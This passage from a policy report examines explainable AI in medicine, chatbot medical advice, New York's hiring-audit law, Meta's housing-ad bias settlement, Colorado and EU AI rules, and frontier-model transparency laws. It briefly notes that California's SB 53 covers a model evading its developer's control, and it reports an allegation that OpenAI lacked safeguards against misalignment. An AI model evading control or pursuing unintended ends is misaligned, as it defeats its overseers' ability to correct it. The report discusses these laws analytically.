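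*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the favorable results. It tested a system that named the features dermatologists look for in a mole and marked where they were. With these explanations, 76 dermatologists scored 82.7%, compared with 79.9% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, though 20 of them did worse with the explanations. An explanation in the user's own professional terms may well be easier to check than a heat map. But the dermatologists saw the same images in both phases, always with the explanations second, so some of the gain could come from practice.

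The best argument against Vaccaro and colleagues' discouraging average is that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case. When people got explanations without this feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people got both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), though this estimate comes from 24 results and the true effect could be zero. No experiment had varied the feedback at random, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. If the finding holds, it will be hard to use in hospitals, because doctors often learn late, or never, whether a diagnosis was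 right.

Doctors can read a reference to published research, so it might seem a safer explanation than a heat map. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their minds. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

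In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source did. Legal research tools create the same problem when they cite a real case for a false claim. However, the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the model's answer, and some may have seen support because the answer had already persuaded them. Nobody saw the answers without sources, so the experiment can't show that the sources did more harm than the answers alone.

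Most of this evidence concerns test cases rather than patients. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits from combining clinicians with AI, but they usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

If the AI alone is often as good as the doctor and the AI together, a hospital could let it decide alone. Average accuracy might rise, but nobody would catch a fault like the age bias before it reached a patient. These experiments suggest that doctors catch such faults less often than regulators assume, but not that they never do. Many proposals for governing deployed systems rely on a person to notice what the engineers missed. The operators who were supposed to check British face matches, and the doctors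 who could have corrected the biased hospital score, did not reliably catch faults either.

### Members of the public with medical questions

People without medical training have less knowledge to check an AI's answer against. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations made lay people more inclined to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. For the public, making answers more accurate therefore looks more promising than explaining them.

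In a preregistered trial published in Nature Medicine in 2026, Bean and colleagues tested whether language models that answer medical questions well also help the people who use them. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes the trial. It used ten medical scenarios, and its 1,298 participants had to identify the relevant conditions and choose what to do. Some had help from a language model, while a control group used their usual resources. The models did well when tested alone. But participants who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than the control group, and they were not significantly better or worse at choosing what to do.

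Mukundan and colleagues report failures at three points in the conversation:

1. Users left out information that the model needed.
2. Models misinterpreted what users told them.
3. Users did not consistently follow the relevant recommendations.

These losses compound. Suppose users mention the decisive symptom 80% of the time, the model then interprets it correctly 90% of the time, and users act on the resulting advice 70% of the time. The exchange succeeds in about 50% of cases (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7). If users kept leaving things out and ignoring advice at the same rates, a perfect model would raise this only to 56%. The usual tests of medical models don't measure these losses because they give the model a complete description of the case and grade its answer.

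This explains why the users did worse than the models, but not why they did worse than the control group. One guess is that people who got a confident answer from a model stopped looking, while those who searched for themselves came across several possibilities.

Replacing human participants with simulated patients may hide the problem. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports tests of six models on 1,273 medical exam questions. Spreading a case over a conversation with an ordinary simulated patient changed accuracy by at most 6 percentage points. When the simulated patients had cognitive biases (habits of thought that distort judgment), accuracy fell markedly for all six models. A developer who tested only with ordinary simulated patients would conclude that the model handles conversations well.

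Chatbots' answers can also be unsafe. In a test by Draelos and colleagues, which Mukundan and colleagues also describe, physicians graded the 888 answers that four public chatbots gave to 222 medical questions. Depending on the chatbot, they judged 5% to 13% of the answers unsafe, meaning that someone who acted on them could come to harm. The physicians were looking for failures, so ordinary users may get unsafe answers less often.

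A slowdown in frontier development would affect these users more than it would affect a hospital running an X-ray classifier, because the public consults general-purpose models directly. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions, so a slowdown could delay that benefit. But the models in the trial already did well on their own. Without waiting for more capable models, developers could train existing ones to ask for missing symptoms, and regulators could require trials with real users before a company offers a model for medical advice.

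### Debugging, appeals and legal review

Explanations may be useful even if they don't help a doctor treat a patient. Engineers might use them to find faults, patients to contest decisions, and courts to review them.

Of these uses, debugging has the most evidence behind it. The heat maps in the JAMA study showed that the biased model was relying on signs of age. An engineer, with more time and fewer distractions than a doctor, might have noticed this after looking through hundreds of them. But the researchers had created the bias themselves, so they knew what to look for. Heat maps that fail the randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues are useless for debugging, because they stay the same whatever the model has learned and so can't reveal that it learned the wrong thing.

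Passing those tests isn't enough either. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two models on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Both models' heat maps passed a randomization test. The researchers then asked whether a model was more likely to be right when its heat map concentrated on the chest, where a radiologist would look.

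A heat map centered on the chest was a poor sign that a flagged finding was correct. In Hanoi, 57% of the findings that one of the models flagged were false. Keeping only the half that the model was most confident about cut this to 42%, while keeping the half whose heat maps were most centered on the chest cut it only to 50%. At the original hospital, selecting by heat map slightly raised the share of false flags. Using the heat maps along with the model's confidence never meaningfully improved error detection. The maps changed from one hospital to another, which might alert engineers that conditions have changed, but they didn't always change in the same direction. A hospital would do better to monitor the model's confidence.

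Simple experiments on the model can also find faults that a heat map would hide. Researchers removed the X-ray from LLaVA-RAD's input and learned that the model barely used it. A hospital could run that test before buying a product, without access to the model's internals.

The case for using explanations to contest decisions rests mainly on principle. Mukundan and colleagues argue that people need an effective way to challenge what an institution claims to know about them, and that an account of the model's calculations is not enough. A job applicant might learn which facts lowered a score without learning whether those facts show a lack of integrity or justify a rejection. Likewise, a list of the inputs that lowered a patient's score would probably not have revealed the bias in the US hospital software, which came from the choice to predict costs. The scores from Amsterdam's welfare model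 were traceable, but journalists still could not explain why its bias reversed.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to give information to the organizations that use them and to allow for human oversight. Mukundan and colleagues would go further and make an institution show that its evidence supports each consequential claim, instead of leaving the affected person to disprove it. A court could then examine that evidence even if nobody could explain the model's calculations. But their argument is a legal one, and they don't measure whether such reviews correct more wrong decisions. An unreliable explanation could also mislead a court into upholding a decision for a plausible reason that had no part in producing it.

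## Legal duties on bias: New York's hiring audits and Meta's advertising settlement

Amsterdam tested its welfare model for bias voluntarily, and Microsoft and IBM improved their face-analysis programs after bad publicity. The law can also force organizations to act. New York City requires employers to publish figures on how their hiring software treats different groups, though it does not require them to improve those figures. Few employers published anything, and the city hardly checked. A settlement with the US Justice Department went further than New York's law by requiring Meta, which owns Facebook, to bring a measure of bias in its housing advertisements below agreed limits. Meta changed who saw the advertisements, but outside tests suggest that fewer people saw them as a result.

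### What New York requires of employers

Local Law 144 covers software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. The city passed it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool has three main duties, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026):

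1. Each year, an independent auditor must test the tool for differences by sex, race and ethnicity.
2. The employer must post a summary of the latest results on a website.
3. The employer must tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers to notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must let candidates ask for a different selection process. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1,500 per day.

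The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group chosen most often. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has done what Local Law 144 requires and can go on using the tool. A rejected woman would have to sue under other laws, perhaps with the published figure as evidence.

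The ratio doesn't show whether the tool chose the best candidates, or whether anyone benefited when the ratio improved. The employer in the example could reach 1.0 by cutting the number of men it selects to 30, without selecting any more women.

An audit's result also depends on which records the auditor uses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law lets an auditor leave out certain periods as long as the public summary discloses this. Suppose a tool selected 10 of 50 women and 30 of 50 men in the first half of the year, then 20 of 50 from each group in the second half. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's would be 0.6 for the whole year, but an audit of the second half alone would report 1.0. The auditor might have a good reason to leave out the first half, such as a repair to the tool in June. The law also largely lets the auditor decide how to get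 access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Why a missing audit proved nothing

About ten weeks after enforcement began, *NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black) found only five companies that had published audit results. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger search, in which 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, so fewer than one employer in twenty had visibly published an audit.

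Wright and colleagues could not conclude from a missing audit that any particular employer had broken the law. An employer that posts no audit may be breaking the law, but it may also use no hiring software, or only software that the law does not cover, and its website looks the same in every case.

The city's definition of a covered tool makes this harder to resolve. Under DCWP's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other factors. Suppose a program ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter mostly reads the top 50 résumés. The employer might argue that the program needs no audit because its ranking is only one of several things the recruiter considers. The employer makes the first decision about whether the law applies, and an outsider would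 have to watch the recruiter at work to dispute it.

The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. In nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found, the reported impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have had little bias, or employers with worse ratios may have decided that the law did not cover them.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using AI hiring software even though the city was not enforcing the law. A duty to publish audit results can therefore change behavior without a fine. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because human recruiters can be biased too, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were, and Local Law 144 does not require anyone to audit them.

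### The Comptroller's review and the new commissioner

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), DCWP's commissioner at the time told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to regulate AI, and had not received many complaints.

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, reviewed DCWP's first two years of enforcement and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline posing as complainants, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Applicants who never received a notice would also probably not know that software had been involved. The low number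 of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data used and where the company had posted its results. The agency knew of all 32 companies because researchers had found their published audits, so the check could not catch an employer that had failed to publish a required audit.

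The agency fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether companies renew their audits each year. But Timko and Schmidt report that the agency refused to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It said its resources were limited and it had no evidence of widespread violations.

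DCWP has become more assertive since Zohran Mamdani was elected mayor. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. By April 2026, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) was advising companies to reassess their compliance with the city's rules. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that automated decisions were an early priority for Levine. His AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

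These changes could fix much of what the Comptroller criticized, but it is too early to say whether they have led more employers to publish audits. The duties have not changed. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still told employers to get an audit, publish it and notify candidates, with no minimum ratio to meet.

### How Meta's system chooses who sees a housing advertisement

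A landlord can ask Facebook to advertise an apartment to every adult in a city, but Meta's software determines which of them see the advertisement. Journalists, civil rights auditors and academics found that the software could skew the audience by race and sex even when the advertiser had excluded nobody. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing, and announced a settlement the same day.

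The skew can arise from an auction. When Facebook has room to show somebody an advertisement, Meta compares all the advertisements aimed at that person and gives each one a score. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the software's prediction of how likely a person is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. Suppose a landlord's bid is 10, the quality score is 0.05, and the best rival advertisement scores 0.30. If the software predicts a 3% chance that one woman will click, the landlord's advertisement scores 10 × 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.35 and wins. If it predicts a 2% chance for one man, the score is 0.25, and he sees the rival advertisement instead. If many predictions differ in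 this way, mostly women will see the landlord's advertisement, although the landlord asked to reach everyone.

The settlement required Meta to build a correction, which it called the Variance Reduction System (VRS). It works in four steps:

1. Meta estimates the mix of people who could have seen the advertisement. It counts each person in proportion to how many advertisements of any kind they saw in the previous 30 days.
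2. While the advertisement runs, Meta measures what share of its impressions goes to each group. An impression is one showing of the advertisement to one person.
3. The system compares the two mixes. The "variance" is half the sum of the differences between them, which is not what statisticians mean by the word. If the possible audience is half men and half women, and 40% of impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10 percentage points.
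4. The system raises or lowers the landlord's bids for particular people to bring the two mixes closer together.

In the example, raising the bid for the man by 30% would give a score of 13 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.31, just enough to beat the rival. He would then see the apartment ad, even though the software still predicts that he is less likely to click.

Such a correction requires information about race, which Facebook does not ask its users to state. Meta estimates race from surnames and zip codes, and uses the gender that users report. To protect privacy, the part of the system that adjusts bids receives deliberately imprecise totals for each group and a numerical summary of the person who might see the advertisement, but not any individual's race or gender.

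### The targets and the reviewer

In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the minimum share of housing advertisements that the system had to keep within each limit. The table shows these shares.

| Limit on variance | Advertisements with at least 300 impressions | Advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Gender, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
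| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The targets for race were looser than those for gender. Even among advertisements with 1,000 or more impressions, 19% could exceed the 10% limit for race by any amount.

Meta also agreed to stop using its Special Ad Audience tool for housing advertisements, and not to offer housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe protected groups. Imana and colleagues report that other researchers had found bias in this tool even after a 2019 settlement with a fair housing group was supposed to address the problem. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*. That was the most the Fair Housing Act allowed at the time, but a trivial sum for Meta.

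An outside firm, Guidehouse, had to verify every four months that Meta was meeting the targets. Meta proposed Guidehouse, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and paid it. For each advertisement, Meta supplied the number of impressions by group, and Guidehouse recalculated the variance and the share of advertisements within the limits. Guidehouse could not look inside Meta's systems and did not run its own advertisements. A successful review therefore confirmed that Meta had met the targets according to its own data. Guidehouse also received no information about costs, so it could not have noticed if the correction made housing advertisements more expensive.

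### What the independent tests found

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying advertisements. They ran two copies of each advertisement, declaring only one as a housing advertisement to switch on the correction. Real housing advertisements must be declared, so they used advertisements for other things, including a hair product, golf, universities and insurance. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. They drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and gender, and included equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

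They ran 36 pairs, 18 to measure differences by race and 18 by gender. Without the correction, the race variance exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance fell below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15. Gender was less of a problem, since the variance was below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs even without the correction.

These results probably make the system look slightly better than it is. The researchers could not see Meta's estimate of the possible audience, so they used the average result of the corrected advertisements as the baseline, and the corrected advertisements were bound to look close to their own average. But the change in who saw the hair product advertisement does not depend on that baseline. Its audience was 60% to 65% Black without the correction and about 43% to 44% Black with it. The correction clearly had an effect, which nobody outside Meta had previously confirmed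 with real advertisements.

The correction also made advertising more expensive. On average, the corrected copies reached about 10% fewer people for the same money, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. Meta didn't absorb the added cost, and neither advertisers nor users could see that the correction had caused it.

In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both of the groups compared (Black and white people, or men and women) saw less of the advertisement with the correction on. This is called leveling down, and an employer would be doing the same thing if it improved its impact ratio by rejecting more men. If it happened with an advertisement for an apartment, fewer Black people and fewer white people would hear of the apartment, though the split between them would look fairer.

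The experiment was small, and the two copies of an advertisement went to different people, so the copies may have faced different competition. Declaring that an advertisement was for housing might also have changed its delivery in ways unrelated to the correction. I would treat the 10% and 12% as rough estimates for small campaigns, and they don't measure whether anyone found a home.

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, splitting a $20 budget into separate $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's correction did. The extra cost therefore came from Meta's design and was avoidable. Landlords couldn't use this method themselves, partly because they may not know the race of the people they advertise to, but Meta could do it for them with the estimates it already makes.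 Openly dividing budgets by race might raise other legal objections.

### Ways to meet a target without helping anyone

The settlement's measure was based on impressions, and one person can account for many. If 100 men each see an apartment advertisement once and one woman sees it 100 times, the advertisement counts as perfectly balanced, although only one woman has heard about the apartment. Imana and colleagues recommend counting people rather than impressions.

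The targets also gave every advertisement above the minimum size equal weight, so Meta could have met them by correcting only the smaller campaigns and letting the largest miss the limits. To measure the possible effect, Imana and colleagues looked at almost 33,000 political advertisements with about 1.3 billion impressions in total. Exempting a random 19% of the advertisements would leave about 19% of impressions uncorrected, but exempting the largest 19% would leave about 79% uncorrected. They had no evidence that Meta did this, but the settlement allowed it. They suggested separate targets for large and small advertisers, as well as a check by the reviewer.

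A legal target can make a difference, though. Meta also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, and when the researchers declared the hair product advertisement as one of these, 55% to 60% of its audience was Black. That was much closer to the 60% to 65% with no correction than to the 43% to 44% for housing. The test used one advertisement and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied the same technology much less strongly where no court could check the result.

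This is worrying because the binding targets were temporary. The Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight would last through June 27, 2026. It is unclear from the public record whether Meta has kept the system running since then, or how strictly it applies it. If Meta now treats housing advertisements the way it treated job and credit advertisements, much of the improvement may already be gone.

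### Why the settlement achieved more

The most important difference seems to be that Meta had a numerical target. It had to change its system until enough advertisements fell within the limits, whereas a New York employer with a poor impact ratio only has to publish it. Publication works if readers can punish the company, as they did to some extent with the face-analysis audits, but job applicants who read an unflattering audit may need the job too much to turn it down.

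New York employers hire their own auditors and Meta paid its reviewer, so the two outside checks were more alike than they look. But Meta's reviewer received figures every four months under a process a court could enforce, while DCWP mostly waited for complaints that didn't arrive. Neither arrangement let outsiders verify everything that mattered. The Comptroller's staff found problems in New York by rereading published audits, and Imana and colleagues found the drawbacks of Meta's correction by buying advertisements.

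The size of the penalties explains little of the difference between the two cases. New York's potential penalty is heavier, since an employer that went a year without an audit could owe as much as $547,500 for that one violation, nearly five times what Meta paid. But a large fine deters only if someone is likely to impose it, and Timko and Schmidt report that the city rarely took enforcement action. Meta also faced a federal court that could order it to comply.

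The comparison isn't entirely fair to New York, because the Justice Department had a single defendant with a known fault, and Meta could not claim the settlement did not apply to it. DCWP oversees employers across the city and often cannot tell which of them use a covered tool. Adding a minimum ratio of 0.8 to Local Law 144 would not solve that problem, and might give employers another reason to decide the law doesn't cover them. The city would first need a clearer definition of a covered tool, or a duty on every large employer to say whether it uses such software.

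Targets also suit some systems better than others. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* against fixed targets for the makers of general-purpose models, because nobody knows in advance how such a model will be used or what would count as fair in that use. They propose instead that makers disclose whom they supply and fund research on how design choices affect fairness, and that the organizations using the models test them in context. They concede that disclosure alone may not stop harmful practices. Their objection is weaker for hiring and housing, where the use is known, although lawmakers would still have to choose among measures of fairness that can conflict.

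### Colorado's repeal and Europe's delay

Colorado planned to go further than New York. Its AI Act of 2024 covered software that plays a substantial part in important decisions about people. Developers and users would have had a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Users, such as employers, would also have had to run risk-management programs and assess the software's likely effects.

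The Colorado act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before its start date in February 2026. They could not agree on changes in 2025 and only postponed it to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, which had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

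The new law drops the duty of care, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains, along with the required risk programs and assessments. The remaining duties are mainly to document automated decision tools, tell people about them and respect certain consumer rights. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that a developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

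Colorado has thus moved from a duty to prevent discrimination toward a duty to disclose, which New York's experience suggests is the weaker kind of rule. The new law applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, and employers may well dispute what that means, as they can with New York's definition. But Colorado requires officials to write detailed rules, which could settle some of those disputes in advance.

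The European Union has kept its stricter law but postponed much of it. The EU's AI Act classes certain systems as high-risk, including those used in hiring, education, credit and policing, and puts duties on the companies that make and use them. The rules for these uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the start to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products such as medical devices, the rules start in 2028. The requirements for information and human oversight that might have helped an applicant in Amsterdam are therefore at least a year away.

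One part of the amendment should help engineers find bias. A company can't calculate an impact ratio by race without knowing or estimating people's race, and European privacy law restricts the use of such data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendment widens the legal grounds for using personal data to detect bias. The EU also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the bans begin on December 2, 2026, a year before the postponed rules on hiring.

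These delays give some support to the argument, sometimes made for slowing AI development, that lawmakers need time to catch up, since employers can adopt a new hiring tool much faster than a legislature can write rules for it. But Colorado used its two years to agree on a weaker law, and New York barely enforced the law it had. More time would not have given DCWP the staff to check employers, or made Colorado's legislators want a duty of care.

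## What developers disclose about their most capable models

Lawmakers have mostly asked developers of frontier models for information about the models and the companies' safety work, because these models have no single use to audit, unlike the hiring programs covered by New York's audits. The critics of the 2023 pause letter wanted such disclosure laws, and California, New York and the European Union have since passed some. The first disclosures under California's law were mostly vague, and developers have disclosed the least about the data and computing power used for their models.

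### What a developer can reveal, and to whom

A developer can disclose what data it used, how the model scored on tests, which dangers it looked for before release, and what went wrong afterwards, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done in reports on recent incidents. How much it should disclose depends on the reader. A public account of how a model helped with a cyberattack might help other attackers, but a regulator can receive the details in confidence. Auditors need to run tests as well as read documents, and some proposals call for evaluators to work inside the companies permanently.

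*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between describing training data and giving access to it. A developer might describe the data by listing its sources and disclosing whether they include personal information. It could give access to the whole dataset, to a sample, or only to a search tool that shows an author whether her book is included.

Outsiders can rarely check a developer's description of its training data by prompting the finished model. A model can learn from a book without ever reproducing a passage from it, so an author can't rule out that her book was used just because the model outputs none of it. A matching paragraph doesn't prove that the book was used either, because a model can join fragments learned elsewhere into a word-for-word copy of a passage that was not in its training data.

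### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored developers' openness since 2023. Sayash Kapoor, who criticized the pause letter, is one of the researchers, and his co-author Arvind Narayanan advises them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses.) The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. Two researchers score every indicator separately and settle any disagreements, and then the company can respond. The points are for disclosure, not good conduct, so a company earns the same point for publishing an alarming test result as for publishing a reassuring one.

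| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 companies submitted reports; researchers compiled 6 | 41 | 95 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, but it asked companies for reports, which gave them a chance to publish information they had not previously disclosed. These new disclosures account for much of the rise in scores in 2024.

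The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and adapted 36, making several of them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by saying that its model generated text, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The 2025 edition also added four low-scoring companies: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point drop.

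Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model, and the resulting carbon emissions, in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest, so no later scores show whether the new laws have reversed the trend.

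Companies disclosed most about matters that customers ask about or the law already covers. They earned 69% of the points for acceptable use policies, which say what users may do with a model, but only 26% for computing power and 15% for basic properties of the training data, such as its size and languages. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for the resources used to build their models.

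Twelve of the 13 companies published test results on their models' abilities, but only two published enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model trained on the questions may score well from memory, so readers can't tell how much of a high score reflects ability.

Companies published less about their models' risks than about their capabilities. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results help sell a model, while a published risk may help someone sue the company.

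IBM earned 95 points, the highest score in any edition, which shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. But IBM had less to lose by disclosing, since it sells mainly to businesses and put the whole cost of a small model in the same family at $10 million. The most secretive developers were those whose models rank highest for computing power in outside estimates. The five largest American developers in the index all scored between 31 and 46, which Wan and colleagues interpret as a sign that they want to avoid embarrassment but have little reason to do better.

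Developers who let people download a model may still leave out information about its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases that developers called open. None came with the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### What the laws require

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, covers generative AI that Californians can use, including free products and anything released since 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary of the datasets" on their websites, in the words of the court's opinion quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists most of the 12 topics that the summary must address, including the sources or owners of the data, its size, whether the developer bought or licensed it,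 and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. The law makes no exception for small companies.

California's SB 53, which took effect on the same day, targets catastrophic risks. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The causes it covers include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or evading its developer's control.

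New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, adopt a copyright policy and keep technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. If a model took more than 10^25 calculations to train, the developer must also test it for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

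| Law | Told to the public | Told to the government | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | Summary of training data | Nothing further | $2,500 per violation, under a general consumer law |
| SB 53 | Safety framework; risk summary for each new frontier model | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Safety framework | Serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
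| EU rules | Summary of training data | Technical documents; risk reports and serious incidents for the largest models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

An EU code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that make the largest models send regulators a report on each model's risks. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories scored slightly higher than other companies in the 2025 index, though more open companies may have been more willing to sign. The European Commission could not fine developers until August 2026, so the code relied largely on their goodwill in its first year.

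In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing ends or using means that its developers did not intend) and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own for long periods.

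The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published both the framework and its rating of the model, which is a real benefit of disclosure. But OpenAI had written the rules it was accused of breaking, and a developer that promises less is harder to catch in a violation. SB 53 lets developers weaken their frameworks as long as they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

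The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, found it too early to assess how laws like these affect risk. It came out in February, a month after the Californian laws took effect.

### Facts that don't serve the goal

Shen and colleagues look for three gaps in laws on training data. The first is between lawmakers' goals and the information they require. Supporters of AB 2013 in California's legislature hoped it would help consumers choose products, reduce bias and false outputs, and ease disputes over privacy and copyright. These goals depend on different information, and the law often requires too little of it.

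| Aim | Facts needed | What AB 2013 requires |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer avoids models trained on personal data | Whether the data includes any | That statement |
| An author learns whether a developer used her book | An answer about that book | Whether the data includes any copyrighted work |
| An auditor checks whether the data represents the population | A large random sample, or all the data | General sources, types and size |
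| A researcher checks whether a model saw the test questions | An answer about those questions | Whether and why the developer processed the data |

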